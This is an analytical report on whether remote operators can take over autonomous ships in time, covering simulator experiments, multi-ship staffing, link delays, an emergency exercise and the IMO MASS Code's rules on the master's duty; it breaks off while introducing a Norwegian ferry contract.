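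The network can also be used to infer the likely causes of a failure. When Cheng and colleagues entered both a failed takeover and a failure under manual control as evidence, the probability that the window had been 20 seconds rose to 100%. The probability of the complex condition rose to 85%, and the probability of no pre-warning rose to 75%. Combining these two failures is odd, because a ferry that collided before the takeover had no manual phase to fail in. With a failed takeover as the only evidence, the probabilities in the table are 83% for both the complex condition and no pre-warning.

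### How much the probabilities can bear

The 32 participants were spread over eight combinations of time window, complexity and pre-warning, or four per combination if each contributed one session. The failure rates are consistent with groups of four, since all are multiples of 25%. If there were four sessions per combination, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 60%, and four failures with a true rate as low as 40%. The network uses failure rates of 0% and 100% for these results.

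Cheng and colleagues report ten collisions before takeover, but four sessions per combination would imply six. The groups may have been uneven, or the two figures may cover different sessions. Either way, relying on the exact percentages would be unwise.

Some of the later probabilities are based on even fewer sessions. Three sessions ended in a collision after the takeover, and three entries in the table for manual control contain failures, so each must contain exactly one collision. The entries are one collision in nine sessions for a moderate situation with a strategy, one in four for a moderate situation without one, and one in one for a bad situation without one. The network therefore assigns the last combination a 100% probability of collision on the basis of a single session.

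Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the small dataset makes the probabilities uncertain and suggest updating them with new data. An experiment would need about 100 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 25% to 10%. The Trondheim experiment had 16 gamers and 16 navigators.

The large effects are still credible. If the length of the window made no difference, it would be an unusual coincidence for every failure to occur in the shorter one, and the result has an obvious explanation. The experiment is good evidence that 20 seconds is too short for some people, even when they are seated at the controls and expect to act, but it doesn't reliably show how often operators would fail in service.

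### Boredom and experience

Monitoring time had only minor effects on performance in the experiment, but the longer sessions lasted only about half an hour, which is roughly where Bainbridge put the limit for effective watching. The experiment therefore compared people who were probably still alert with people who might just have started to lose attention. An operator three hours into a night shift could be in a much worse state than either group.

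The detailed results show no clear pattern. Among participants who took over successfully in the 20-second window, half of those who had monitored for 30 minutes then kept a good distance from both boats, compared with none of those who had monitored for five minutes. The boredom of longer monitoring is unlikely to have improved their steering. The groups were very small, and the comparison leaves out everyone who collided before taking over.

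The similar results for gamers and navigators are limited evidence about the value of navigational experience. Veitch and colleagues found that both groups had skills they could transfer to the task. But moving a small, slow ferry out of the way with a joystick gave navigators little chance to use their knowledge of COLREG, radar or how a heavy ship turns. Gamers may also have been more familiar with simulated views and controls. The two groups' advantages could have cancelled out, and a group of 16 is too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that future studies separate experience into parts, such as knowledge of traffic and skill with the interface.

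The interviews were also a weak way to measure detection. No condition had a significant effect on whether participants reported noticing the danger, not even the pre-warning. Someone who has just avoided or caused a collision may not remember accurately when they first saw the boat. Cheng and colleagues recommend more objective data, and an eye tracker like the one in the Japanese experiment could supply some.

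### When the system warns, waits and then acts

In the Trondheim tests, the ship collided if the operator did nothing. If the system instead carries out its own manoeuvre unless the operator objects, the operator has to act quickly and also judge whether the system is wrong.

A separate Norwegian experiment tested this arrangement with seven second-year deck officers. In a full bridge simulator, each supervised an 80-metre container ship in the same eight traffic situations, in random order. The researchers took the situations from real ferry crossings in a fjord three to four nautical miles wide. When the ship approached a difficult encounter, the officer was called to the bridge and saw the planned manoeuvre as a dotted line on the chart. The system waited one to two minutes, then carried out the manoeuvre.

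The researchers had written the planned manoeuvres by hand to include mistakes, so some were dangerous or poor. Three experts had independently judged whether each situation needed an intervention. The officers could therefore err by failing to intervene in time when the plan was bad, or by intervening when it was acceptable.

Across the 56 runs, officers missed as many necessary interventions as they made unnecessary ones, and they correctly intervened as often as they correctly held back. An intervention was therefore needed in 28 runs and not needed in the other 28. The individual results imply at least seven errors of each type, so the officers missed at least 25% of the necessary interventions and intervened in at least 25% of the runs that did not need it.

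The officers differed widely in how often they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight situations, catching all four bad plans but also interrupting three of the four acceptable ones. A company that measured only missed interventions would rate this officer as perfect. Another intervened only twice and so missed at least two bad plans.

All seven officers correctly intervened in one situation, but in another, five of the seven intervened although the experts saw no need. There, a ferry that should have kept its course gave way to a larger cruise ship, which made the traffic harder to predict. Two of the five unnecessary interventions brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel. Interviews afterwards showed that the officers had not realised this and thought their awareness had been adequate.

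Some unnecessary interventions were less serious. Several officers said they had intervened because they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre immediately rather than wait for the system. A button to approve the plan and start it at once would have let them do so without taking control. It would also have made the results clearer by separating officers who disagreed with the plan from those who were impatient.

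Officers who felt they understood the system's reasoning were not clearly more accurate than the others and did not clearly intervene less. This is a problem for any procedure that tells an operator to intervene when in doubt, because the officers who made mistakes did not necessarily have doubts.

#### When supervision adds anything

Whether such a supervisor improves safety depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose the system sends 2,000 alerts, and the operator misses 25% of the bad plans and interrupts 25% of the good ones, the lowest rates that fit the experiment. Suppose also that one unnecessary intervention in ten creates a dangerous situation, though this rate is an assumption.

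| Share of plans that are bad | Dangerous situations without an operator | Bad plans the operator misses | Dangers the operator creates | Total with an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 250 | 25 | 275 |
| 10% | 200 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 2% | 40 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

With these figures, the operator helps a great deal when half of the plans are bad, as in the experiment. The benefit disappears when about 3% are bad, and below that the operator does more harm than good. If four in ten unnecessary interventions were dangerous, as in the cruise ship situation, the benefit would disappear at about 12%.

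The calculation is only an illustration. Operators who learn that the system is nearly always right would probably intervene less, making fewer unnecessary interventions but missing more necessary ones. The situations were also deliberately hard, and the officers did well in the simple ones. Even so, the supervisor of a good system should rarely intervene without reason, and an experiment that counts only successful rescues does not measure unnecessary interventions.

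The officers' task was probably harder in some ways than it would be in service, because they had never worked with the system before and saw only the planned route, with no explanation and no indication of which vessels the system had detected. But they knew that every call concerned a difficult situation and that the system might be wrong. They also did not have to watch for hours beforehand, so the results apply more to officers on call than to operators who monitor continuously.

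### From a canal to a shipping lane

All of these participants expected something to happen, because they had volunteered for an experiment on interventions. In Trondheim, they had also already dealt with one emergency when the second began. A remote operator might go weeks without an emergency. The measured rates of failing to notice a danger or to start acting are therefore probably lower than they would be in normal service, although professional operators' greater training would help them.

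Another problem is that every participant in Trondheim did the handover first and the takeover second. If they performed equally well in both, it could mean that takeovers are no harder than handovers, or that practice with the first emergency made up for the difficulty of having to detect the second. Reversing the order for half of the participants would have separated the two explanations.

The time windows do not transfer directly to larger ships either. The simulated ferry was short and slow, so an operator could still prevent a collision a few seconds before impact. For the two cargo ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each, the last effective turn came two minutes before the collision, so an alert 60 seconds before it would be too late. To give the operator 60 seconds before that last turn, the alert would have to come when the ships were still 1.5 miles or more apart.

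On a cargo ship, the operator would also have to consider more before acting than in the canal, where moving out of the second boat's path was usually enough. They would have to check for shallow water and other vessels, and might wait a minute to see whether the turn was working. An earlier alert would help with this, and so would practice on a simulator that models the ship they will operate.

The same laboratory later ran trials on the water. After harbour runs with *milliAmpere1*, Christensen and colleagues concluded that operators would have benefited from knowing when the system had last detected the hazard and whether it was still tracking it. Without this information, operators spent time searching the picture for something the system might already have lost.

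Those runs had no comparison group and used one vessel and one type of hazard, so they do not test the Trondheim results, but they do suggest another way to use those results. If people often fail with 20 seconds and usually manage with 60, a fallback manoeuvre that reliably adds 40 seconds may help more than a better display. The manoeuvre would have to differ from the simulated ferry's stop, which created the emergency.

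The three-ferry result remains the most inconvenient finding for companies that want each operator to supervise several ships. As of December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

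## One operator, several ships and unreliable links

Companies want one person to supervise several ships mainly to save money. Staffing a desk around the clock takes at least four or five people, so a company that gives every ship its own desk needs nearly as many navigators ashore as it had on board. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) visited ferries and control centres, mostly in the Nordic countries, and drew on input from 44 maritime professionals. They describe one company whose business model depended largely on cutting onboard crews, which it estimated accounted for 50 to 60% of operating costs on short routes. Officers are also scarce. Krogness cites a 2021 industry report that predicted a shortage of about 89,000 officers by 2026.

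The Norwegian trial with three ships is a limited precedent because it did not test whether one navigator can keep three ships clear of traffic. Workboat365, which calls the project Chief-to-Shore, describes the operator on the first shift as a technician, with the navigators still aboard. The trial is useful evidence that one person ashore can look after machinery on three ships.

### Average workload and overlapping calls

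Suppose each ship needs help once every ten hours, and each intervention takes 15 minutes. An operator with ten ships would get an average of one call an hour and be busy a quarter of the time. The operator would have time for more ships on average, but could be busy with one ship when another needs help immediately.

If ships call independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the chance that another ship calls during an intervention is

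*1 − exp(−r(N − 1)d)*

where *r* is the number of calls per ship per hour, *N* the number of ships and *d* the length of the intervention in hours. On average, the other ships make *r(N − 1)d* calls in that time, and the exponential term is the chance that they make none. With three ships, the average is 0.1 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.05 calls, which gives a chance of about 5%. With ten ships it is 0.225 calls, or about 20%.

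| Ships per operator | Time busy, 15-minute interventions | Chance of another call in 15 minutes | Chance of another call in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 6 | 15% | 12% | 39% |
| 10 | 25% | 20% | 59% |

An operator with ten ships would face overlapping calls once or twice in an eight-hour shift, while an operator with three would face them about once in eight or nine shifts. The length of each intervention matters as much as the number of calls, and it should include the time needed to return the ship to its route, hand control back and catch up on the other ships.

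Switching between ships can also cause mistakes. Man and Persson's interviewees worried about a "carryover effect", in which an operator applies assumptions about one ship to another. For example, an operator who has just steered a ship with a shoal to port may avoid turning the next ship to port, even though the water there is deep. In the Trondheim experiment by Veitch and colleagues, participants performed worse with three ferries than with one.

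### When the whole fleet calls at once

The formula fails when one event affects several ships. If ten ships called independently, the chance that the other nine would all call during a given 15-minute intervention would be about three in a million billion. A fog bank over the fjord where they all sail could cause this several times a winter.

Even if only one call in ten comes from an event that affects every ship, and the average number of calls stays the same, the chance of an overlap with three ships rises from 5% to about 14%. Overlaps caused by these shared events are also worse, because all three ships need help at once. With ten ships, an operator who spends 15 minutes on each reaches the last one after two hours and 15 minutes. Each ship's fallback state would have to stay safe for that long, well beyond the 30 minutes that might seem a cautious test for a single ship.

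A satellite outage can affect ships that are far apart. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a US Navy test off California in August 2025. A global failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut off two dozen uncrewed vessels and halted operations for almost an hour. Extra operators would be useful when the link returned and every vessel needed checking, but they would not have helped during the outage because nobody could reach the vessels.

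A faulty software update can have the same effect if a company installs it on all its ships in one night. Installing it on one ship first would be an easy precaution.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a similar problem for remote operators who help driverless cars. In its model, requests arrive in batches, mainly because a car that needs help sends many possible future scenarios to different operators at once. The number of operators is chosen so that demand exceeds capacity with only some small probability. When requests arrive one at a time, the probability that all operators are busy when a request arrives describes the risk well. With batches, some operators may be free but too few for the whole batch, so the planner has to decide whether immediate help for only part of a batch is enough.

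A bigger control centre does not solve the problem. When calls are independent, random peaks become smaller relative to the total as a fleet grows. Daw and colleagues prove that the relative peaks do not shrink if calls arrive in batches that grow along with the number of operators. So if fog can stop the whole fleet, a centre with 100 ships needs about as many operators per ship as a centre with ten. The study still found remote help much more efficient than a safety driver in every car, but a stopped ship, unlike a stopped car, can drift onto a shoal while it waits.

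### The Code's staffing rules

IMO's MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A remote operations centre that runs several ships should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each one, plus a joint plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every government that issued a manning document must approve the joint plan. Without this plan, a company with three documents that each require one navigator on watch could try to use the same person for all three.

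Staffing should account for normal operation, fallback states and emergencies. If a company adds a second ship to a centre approved for one, the government may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. This is sensible because the operator is no longer always free to attend to the first ship. The same applies to each additional ship.

Desks that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let an operator pass the alerts for selected ships to another desk. An abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship counts as an alarm. The Code's alert rules therefore cover events that affect several ships, but its staffing rules do not explicitly address how many ships might need a person at once. Its chapter on risk assessment covers events that affect several systems, but is written with a single ship in mind. A government could close this gap by approving a joint plan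 only after a drill in which every ship calls for a person within five minutes.

Passing alerts to another operator works only if that operator has time for them. Man and Persson describe one centre where a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet while a colleague deals with a critical event. Participants thought this arrangement could become fragile with more ships. Another company envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six ships, which is two to three ships per navigator.

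Too many alerts per ship can also overwhelm a team. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. An operator with six such ships might spend much of a quiet shift dismissing false alarms, so reducing false alarms may free up attention more cheaply than hiring more people.

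### What a poor link does to a handover

A handover to shore depends on a radio link, which can be poor in several ways.

**Delay** means the operator sees the ship's situation as it was a moment earlier. A one-second delay hardly matters when the operator orders a new heading two miles from the nearest traffic, because a ship at 15 knots moves less than eight metres in that time. It matters more when the operator is steering by joystick near a quay, because they see the bow start to turn late, keep pushing and then have to correct the other way. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that delays beyond about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres.

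**Frozen or reduced video** is more deceptive. A picture of calm water looks the same whether it is live or ten seconds old, but in ten seconds two ships closing at 30 knots get about 150 metres nearer. If the software lowers the picture quality to save capacity, large ships stay visible while a kayak may disappear. The screen should show the age of each picture and mark old ones clearly, for instance by greying them out.

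When a link is unreliable, the operator may not know whether a command took effect. If an operator orders 20 degrees of starboard rudder and nothing changes on the screen, the order or its confirmation may have been lost, or the ship may just be slow to turn. The operator can safely repeat "rudder 20 degrees to starboard", but repeating "10 degrees more" could apply the change twice. Orders should expire, so that a turn that was correct before the link dropped does not begin eight seconds later.

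If the link is lost completely, the ship must rely on its fallback state, and this can happen when the operator is most needed. A fire may damage the antenna's power supply, or a dock crane may block the signal while the ship is berthing. A link that works 99.9% of the time may therefore be much less reliable during emergencies.

### Measured delays and the connectivity rules

Signals sent through a geostationary satellite take at least 240 milliseconds to arrive because of the distance, according to the survey *Maritime Communications* (2022). An order and the picture of its effect each make that journey, so the operator waits about half a second even with perfect equipment. Satellites in low orbit are much closer. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (2026) reports a delay of about 20 milliseconds between two ships' Starlink terminals and the point where the satellite network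 joins the internet. The terminals switched satellites every 15 seconds, which affected the delay.

*FjordLink* (Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel, 2025) compared Starlink with two 5G mobile networks on a research vessel in Germany's Kiel Fjord, using more than 500,000 measurements collected over four months. The table gives round-trip times while the vessel was moving.

| Network | Median delay | Delay exceeded 1% of the time | Average upload speed |
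|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 46 ms | 82 ms | 35 Mbit/s |
| Deutsche Telekom 5G | 38 ms | 450 ms | 49 Mbit/s |
| Vodafone 5G | 41 ms | 1,376 ms | 41 Mbit/s |

All three networks had equally good median delays, but in the slowest 1% of measurements, Vodafone's delay exceeded the one-second limit that the pilotage specialists suggested. Vodafone's corresponding figure in port was only 118 milliseconds, so the long delays mostly occurred as the vessel moved away from the masts. A company that tested its link only at the quay would have missed them. Starlink had the steadiest delay but the lowest upload speed, and Denizer and colleagues conclude that using several cameras would require video that adapts to the available capacity.

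Links can also be unreliable in harbours. Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025), in *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, tested remote control of a small vessel in the German port of Emden. Control requests took about 280 milliseconds on a 5G network and 625 on an older LTE network, both within the one-second limit in a classification society's guidelines. But the LTE network lost 15 to 24% of the video data, compared with 3 to 5% on 5G. When a second desk in the control centre connected over LTE, the link failed completely. The signal also weakened near dry docks and cranes.

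The failure with a second desk matters for handovers because both desks may briefly need a ship's data while one operator passes it to another. Screens that switch to a full picture after an alert, as in the SEAMLESS project, also need the most capacity during the handover. The US Navy had a related problem in April 2025, when Starlink struggled to keep a solid connection to several uncrewed boats and flying drones at once. According to a Navy report quoted by Marine Link, reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load".

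Network delay is only part of the delay the operator experiences. In a remote-driving study with 25 participants in a car simulator, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) measured about 413 milliseconds from camera to screen before they added any network delay. Better equipment may reduce this delay. Ocean Autonomy's *Remotely Controlled Ferry Demonstrated at Nyhavna* reports a delay of well under 200 milliseconds for high-definition video over 5G, in a test where an operator ashore steered a ferry around other vessels in Trondheim and docked it.

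IMO's connectivity rules address most of these problems without setting numerical limits. The link's capacity, delay and reliability must be adequate for safe operation, and the link must keep its capacity after any single failure. The company must set requirements for each voyage phase and operating mode, monitor performance against them, and have the ship enter a fallback state if necessary. When capacity drops, important data must take priority. The Emden test system did not prioritise data in this way, and Bokern and colleagues think their results show the need to do so.

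The single-failure rule is probably the most valuable of these. Starlink and a mobile network complement each other well because Starlink works far from shore and the mobile network has more upload capacity near it. Two Starlink terminals would protect a ship against a broken antenna but would not have helped in the August 2025 outage.

### The *Estelle* exercise

Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, staged several emergencies in a row on the *Estelle*, an automated ferry that carries up to 24 passengers across a canal in Stockholm. The ferry normally has one operator aboard. For the exercise, he acted as a remote operator on the ferry's own bridge, with the windows covered, and had only camera pictures, sensor data on a chart and the thruster controls. Three researchers played passengers, and three members of the Stockholm Fire Department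 took part as rescuers.

1. A dummy fell overboard. The operator raised the alarm and held the ferry near the casualty, a passenger threw a lifebuoy, and the fire department recovered the dummy.
2. A simulated battery fire filled the passenger deck with artificial smoke, and the operator guided the passengers to the rescue boat.
3. The operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an object. He anchored it remotely, and the fire department towed it and tried to manoeuvre it to a dock.

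The operator had to follow the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers at the same time, which he described as "too many external links". He was responsible for only one vessel. If he had been responsible for three, he would have had little attention left for the other two, perhaps for a long time. The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would need about 15 minutes to reach the ferry, or up to 45 if crews were busy. At the illustrative call rate, there is an 18% chance that one of two other ships would call during an hour-long emergency.

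Handing tasks to the rescuers has limits too. They normally rely on a crew who know the vessel, and one rescuer doubted that all his colleagues would be comfortable using an unfamiliar computer screen, even with instructions. The ferry's firefighting system could not be activated from shore. Participants wanted a few standard physical controls that would work without a link, such as a lever to drop the anchor. The operator also proposed a safety centre that would answer passengers' general questions for many ferries, so he could concentrate on the emergency.

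The operator found the simulated control centre calmer than his safety drills as a captain, and thought this could help him think clearly. He also warned that an emergency on a screen could feel like a video game. This was a single exercise, and a real emergency would probably be harder. The weather was good, everyone had been briefed on the scenarios, and the operator was still aboard and could feel the ferry move. Remote anchoring also worked after control was lost, but it would have failed if all contact had been lost.

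### Pooled teams and takeover specialists

A company can reduce overlaps without hiring anyone by letting operators share their ships. With the earlier figures, if three operators have ten ships each, a ship that calls finds its operator busy about 20% of the time. If the three share all 30 ships, it finds all three operators busy only about 4% of the time.

A further step is to have specialist takeover operators handle every intervention while other staff only watch. The 30 ships would make 24 calls in an eight-hour shift, so three specialists would handle eight each, compared with two or three for an operator watching three ships. The extra practice would counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, and the specialists would not have to stay alert through hours of monitoring.

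Pooling operators does not help when all 30 ships need one at once. Three operators who take 15 minutes per ship still reach the last ships after two hours and 15 minutes, the same as if each had been assigned ten ships. A company needs either enough operators for such an event or fallback states that ships can hold until an operator is free. It could also keep some ships in port when fog is forecast.

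The other drawback is that a specialist who was not watching the ship must first work out what is happening. By Fjørtoft and Rødseth's estimates, that can add nearly two minutes to the response. A watcher can shorten this delay with a briefing, if there is time for one. A specialist brought in when a ship is 60 seconds from danger does not have the ample time that IMO's Code calls for.

In urgent cases, it is better for the watcher to keep the ship in trouble and pass the quiet ships to a colleague, who has time to get to know them. Specialists suit slower problems, such as a sensor fault in open water. This division assumes that the watcher knows the ship in trouble better than a specialist would, which becomes less likely as the number of ships grows. A watcher who sees only the most critical information from ten ships may know little more about any one of them than the specialist does.

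## The master's duty to take over

IMO's MASS Code makes one human master responsible for each ship at any given time, even when software is navigating, and regardless of how a company divides its ships among operators. The duty to take over is fair only if the master, or the people on watch, can carry it out.

### What the Code asks of people

Four provisions set out the duty:

- Every ship has a human master with the means to intervene when necessary.
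- The crew and remote operators who manage the ship are "always able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task.
- They get ample time and sufficient information to become aware of the situation, assume responsibility and exercise control.
- Before command passes to a remote operations centre, within one or between two, the new master gets enough time to become aware of the situation and fully familiar with the ship and the centre.

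None of these provisions specifies a time in seconds or minutes. The government that approves the ship must decide how much time is ample, and two governments could reach very different figures for the same ship.

An operator ashore can control the ship while the master on board remains in command. The company's safety management system has to preserve the master's overriding authority, so the master can overrule the operator. But this authority is useful only if the master knows what the operator is doing.

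If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. Read literally, this applies even when a technician boards a crewless ship to repair its radar, so a master would have to go along and take command from the master ashore. The provision on changes of command doesn't mention transfers from a centre to a ship, so the boarding master would have to rely on the general provision on ample time, which also covers crew.

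### The argument for a standing duty

The Code's reason for the duty is that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations. In full, the argument might run as follows:

1. Automation has limits, and nobody can foresee all of them.
2. A qualified human can handle situations beyond those limits.
3. Designers and companies can give that human enough time and information.
4. A qualified human must therefore always stand ready.

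Many researchers and seafarers accept something like this. In describing a project on remotely supervised ferries, NTNU argues that automation will inevitably fail and that a navigator must then act quickly. Aalberg and Kongsvik, researchers at the university, analysed open-ended answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *12 grunner til at sjøfolk har lav tillit til selvkjørende skip*, the 12 themes they found included a need for human override and worries about emergencies. One officer wrote that "automation is fallible and must be monitored and supervised by humans", as translated in Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026). Such answers are good evidence of what worries officers, but not of whether those worries are justified.

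#### Can anyone foresee all the limits?

Designers probably cannot specify in advance every condition that requires a human to take over, since they can list only the conditions they have thought of. An unforeseen limit may also cause a silent failure, in which the software never calls the human.

Software can detect a symptom of a failure, such as a disagreement between two sensors, without knowing the cause. If a failure has no detectable symptoms, someone would already have to be watching to catch it, and people are bad at monitoring.

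Humans have unforeseen limits too, so by the same argument software should be ready to take over from them. MarineLink describes an approach by the technology company ABB that is meant to maintain situational awareness even if the responsible human fails. A human should still be ready to take over from the software.

#### Can a qualified human handle what the machine cannot?

Officers who are standing by sometimes fail to take over when they should. The seven deck officers in the Norwegian simulator experiment missed at least a quarter of the necessary interventions, even though they knew the system might be wrong. Standing by may also make people worse at the job. One officer in the survey wrote that crews "are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything".

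However, seafarers have abilities that software may lack. In Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, Aalberg argues that they are better at anticipating how weather, wind and traffic will affect a vessel, and that they deal with unforeseen events. The human also only has to do better, on average, than the ship's fallback would do alone. A weaker form of the claim therefore holds: a qualified human who has kept in practice can handle some situations that the machine cannot.

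#### Can the human get enough time?

Earlier alerts, lower speeds or better fallbacks can give operators enough time to take over in most cases, though not when a speedboat suddenly turns across the bow. Companies and designers therefore have to build that time into the ship and its route, because without it operators cannot perform their duty.

#### Does it follow that someone must always stand ready?

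Even if all the premises are true, they imply only that someone must be able to act before the ship becomes unsafe, not at every moment. An on-call crew like the one Wróbel and colleagues considered can meet this condition. If a ship can hold a safe position for 30 minutes, a master who needs ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation can take over in time.

### Reading the two provisions together

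Under the Code, people must always be prepared to take over without risk, and they must also have ample time before they do. If "always prepared" means ready at any instant, the two provisions conflict, because someone who needs time to understand a situation can't take over instantly. No ship could meet that standard, including a conventional ship whose master is asleep.

A more lenient reading would require operators to take over only when they have had ample time. But then nobody would have a duty to act in a sudden emergency, and companies would have little reason to give them that time.

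The provision on readiness begins with how the company allocates functions to humans and software. Its most consistent reading is that a company may give a function to software only if a person can take it over before the ship becomes unsafe without them. On this reading, the company must provide the ample time promised. The manning chapter supports this, since it bars companies from giving remote operators any duty they cannot perform safely and effectively from the centre.

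Suppose a ship doing 12 knots loses its radar 555 metres before a bend. It can safely follow its track to the bend, which it will reach in 90 seconds, but it cannot detect traffic beyond that point. Fjørtoft and Rødseth estimate that an operator busy with another ship may need two minutes to take over, so the ship could reach the bend first. At 8 knots, the ship would take 135 seconds to cover the same distance, leaving a margin of only 15 seconds. The company could also assign an operator to watch only that ship before it reaches this stretch.

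Every takeover carries some risk, so "without risk" needs a similar interpretation. A takeover that adds only a small and tolerable risk would be consistent with the Code's other provisions on fallbacks and software.

This reading doesn't solve the speedboat case, in which nobody ashore can take over in time. The company would have to show that the software handles such hazards at least as well as a conventional ship does, and the human's role would be to check beforehand that the software was fit to sail. Governments could settle the matter in the mandatory version of the Code by replacing "always able and prepared" with "able to take over within the time that the ship can remain safe without them".

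### How the text took shape

IMO members found the human-element chapter hard to finish. In March 2025, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom drafted a proposal for it with the Nautical Institute, a professional body, and international federations of shipmasters and transport unions. The draft, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Development of a Goal-Based Instrument for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025), would have narrowed the chapter to manning and training, since other chapters now covered matters such as the design of controls. The adopted Code's chapter is similarly narrow and uses much of the same wording.

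| Subject | Earlier text | 2025 proposal | Adopted Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's role | Ultimate responsibility and authority over operational decisions | Responsible for safe operation at all times | As proposed; the company must also preserve the master's overriding authority |
| Means to intervene | In the human-element chapter | Not in this chapter | In the provisions on human oversight |
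| Crew and remote operators | Crew overrule operators on the safety of people on board (not agreed) | Clear lines of authority between them | As proposed |
| Time before taking command | No provision | Time to become fully familiar with ship and centre | Also time to become aware of the situation |
| Poor radio links | No provision | Manning levels take them into account | Nothing in the manning chapter |
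| Over-reliance on automation | Operators learn about its dangers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the training provisions |

Adding awareness to the rule on command improves it, because a master can know a ship thoroughly without knowing which ferry is about to cross its bow.

Dropping over-reliance from the list of competences is harder to defend, given the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. The sponsors wanted the Code to set only high-level training requirements and leave the details to a specialist committee, so the subject may return. They were also concerned that remote operators should not perform safety-critical duties over a degraded radio link. The adopted Code deals with poor links in its connectivity chapter.

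The sponsors also objected to letting the crew overrule remote operators in every matter of safety on board. They thought this could make it unclear who was in charge, and preferred to keep particular tasks away from remote operators, such as confirming that an enclosed space is safe to work in.

An earlier IMO group had supported in principle letting one master be responsible for several ships, but nobody had worked out the conditions. The Council of the EU's document suggests addressing this during the experience-building phase. The adopted manning chapter limits each ship to one master at a time but does not limit how many ships one master may have.

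Some of these disagreements came up again when the Committee met to adopt the Code in May 2026. IMO's report of the session records one view that the human element must remain central, with effective human oversight in every mode of operation, and another that the Code should not create unintended barriers to new technology. The Cook Islands thought the draft gave too little consideration to the human element, and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries.

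One delegation doubted that anyone had enough experience to decide whether a remote operations centre could count as directly associated with a ship's bridge. The working group kept the provision that lets governments decide this. The Committee agreed that the Code did not yet need separate provisions on how masters delegate their tasks. Detailed training guidance is due during the experience-building phase, and mandatory standards are due later. Until then, no international standard specifies what a remote operator must be able to do in a takeover.

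### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation and society, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that runs it.

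Suppose a navigation system fails to detect a ferry in time and alerts the operator 15 seconds before the last moment when a manoeuvre could prevent a collision. People need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simple situations, so the operator acts too late. The log shows that a qualified human had control when the ships collided, and a hurried investigator could end the inquiry there without recognising that the operator had no realistic chance of preventing the collision.

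Aalberg and Alsos argue in *Griper kapteinen inn når en selvkjørende ferge feiler?* (Teknisk Ukeblad) that the maritime industry often blames the captain even when technology or organisation contributed to an accident. They ask who would be at fault if an automated ferry hit the quay because nobody took over in time.

Some captains who take the blame are not in a moral crumple zone. In May 2025, the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* ran ashore in Norway, a few metres from a house. Another officer had the watch, but the captain had forgotten to switch on the alarm that checks whether the officer on watch is responding. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, the captain admitted guilt and received a suspended sentence of 30 days. He had been busy with a problem with the ship's cargo and depth, but he could have switched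 on the alarm.

A reasonable test of blame is whether the person could have prevented the accident with the time and information they had. The ship's logs can help answer this if they record when the alert came and what was on the screen. Blame is harder to assign when the operator was inattentive. An operator who fails to notice a boat after three hours of uneventful watching could have seen it, but a company that relies on people to stay alert for that long should expect some of them to fail, so it deserves part of the blame.

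#### Why name one person at all?

Naming one responsible person can make it harder for companies and states to escape accountability. An autonomous ship may involve a software supplier, a shipping company and, as the Code allows, a separate company that runs the remote operations centre. After an accident, each could blame the others or the government that approved the ship. A master with real authority can refuse to sail with too few operators, and can testify after an accident about what the company provided. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also requires each state to put a qualified master in charge of every ship that flies its flag, so a state cannot register a ship for which nobody is responsible.

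This defence works only if the master's responsibility adds to that of the companies rather than replacing it. The Code provides some support for this, since organisations that develop, deploy or operate the software should have mechanisms to ensure accountability, and an auditor should be able to trace the software back to them. But the provision sets no penalties and does not determine who pays for damage.

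At the adopting session, one state raised the possibility of strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Under strict liability, a company pays for damage whether or not anyone was at fault. Victims would not have to prove operator error, which would remove one reason to look for it. Strict liability would not prevent criminal cases like that of the *NCL Salten*'s captain. The preamble of the adopted Code does not mention liability.

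Naming one master is therefore worthwhile only if that master has enough authority to carry out the job. For example, a master ashore who is responsible for ten ships and cannot refuse an eleventh serves mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong.

### When intervening costs money

A Norwegian ferry contract raises the question of whether people will intervene when they have the power to. The ferry company Fjord1 (2024) signed a contract with Norway's public roads administration to run four ferries between Lavik and Oppedal from 2026 to 2034, with 23 functions to automate. The Code doesn't apply to these ferries because they carry passengers on a domestic route.

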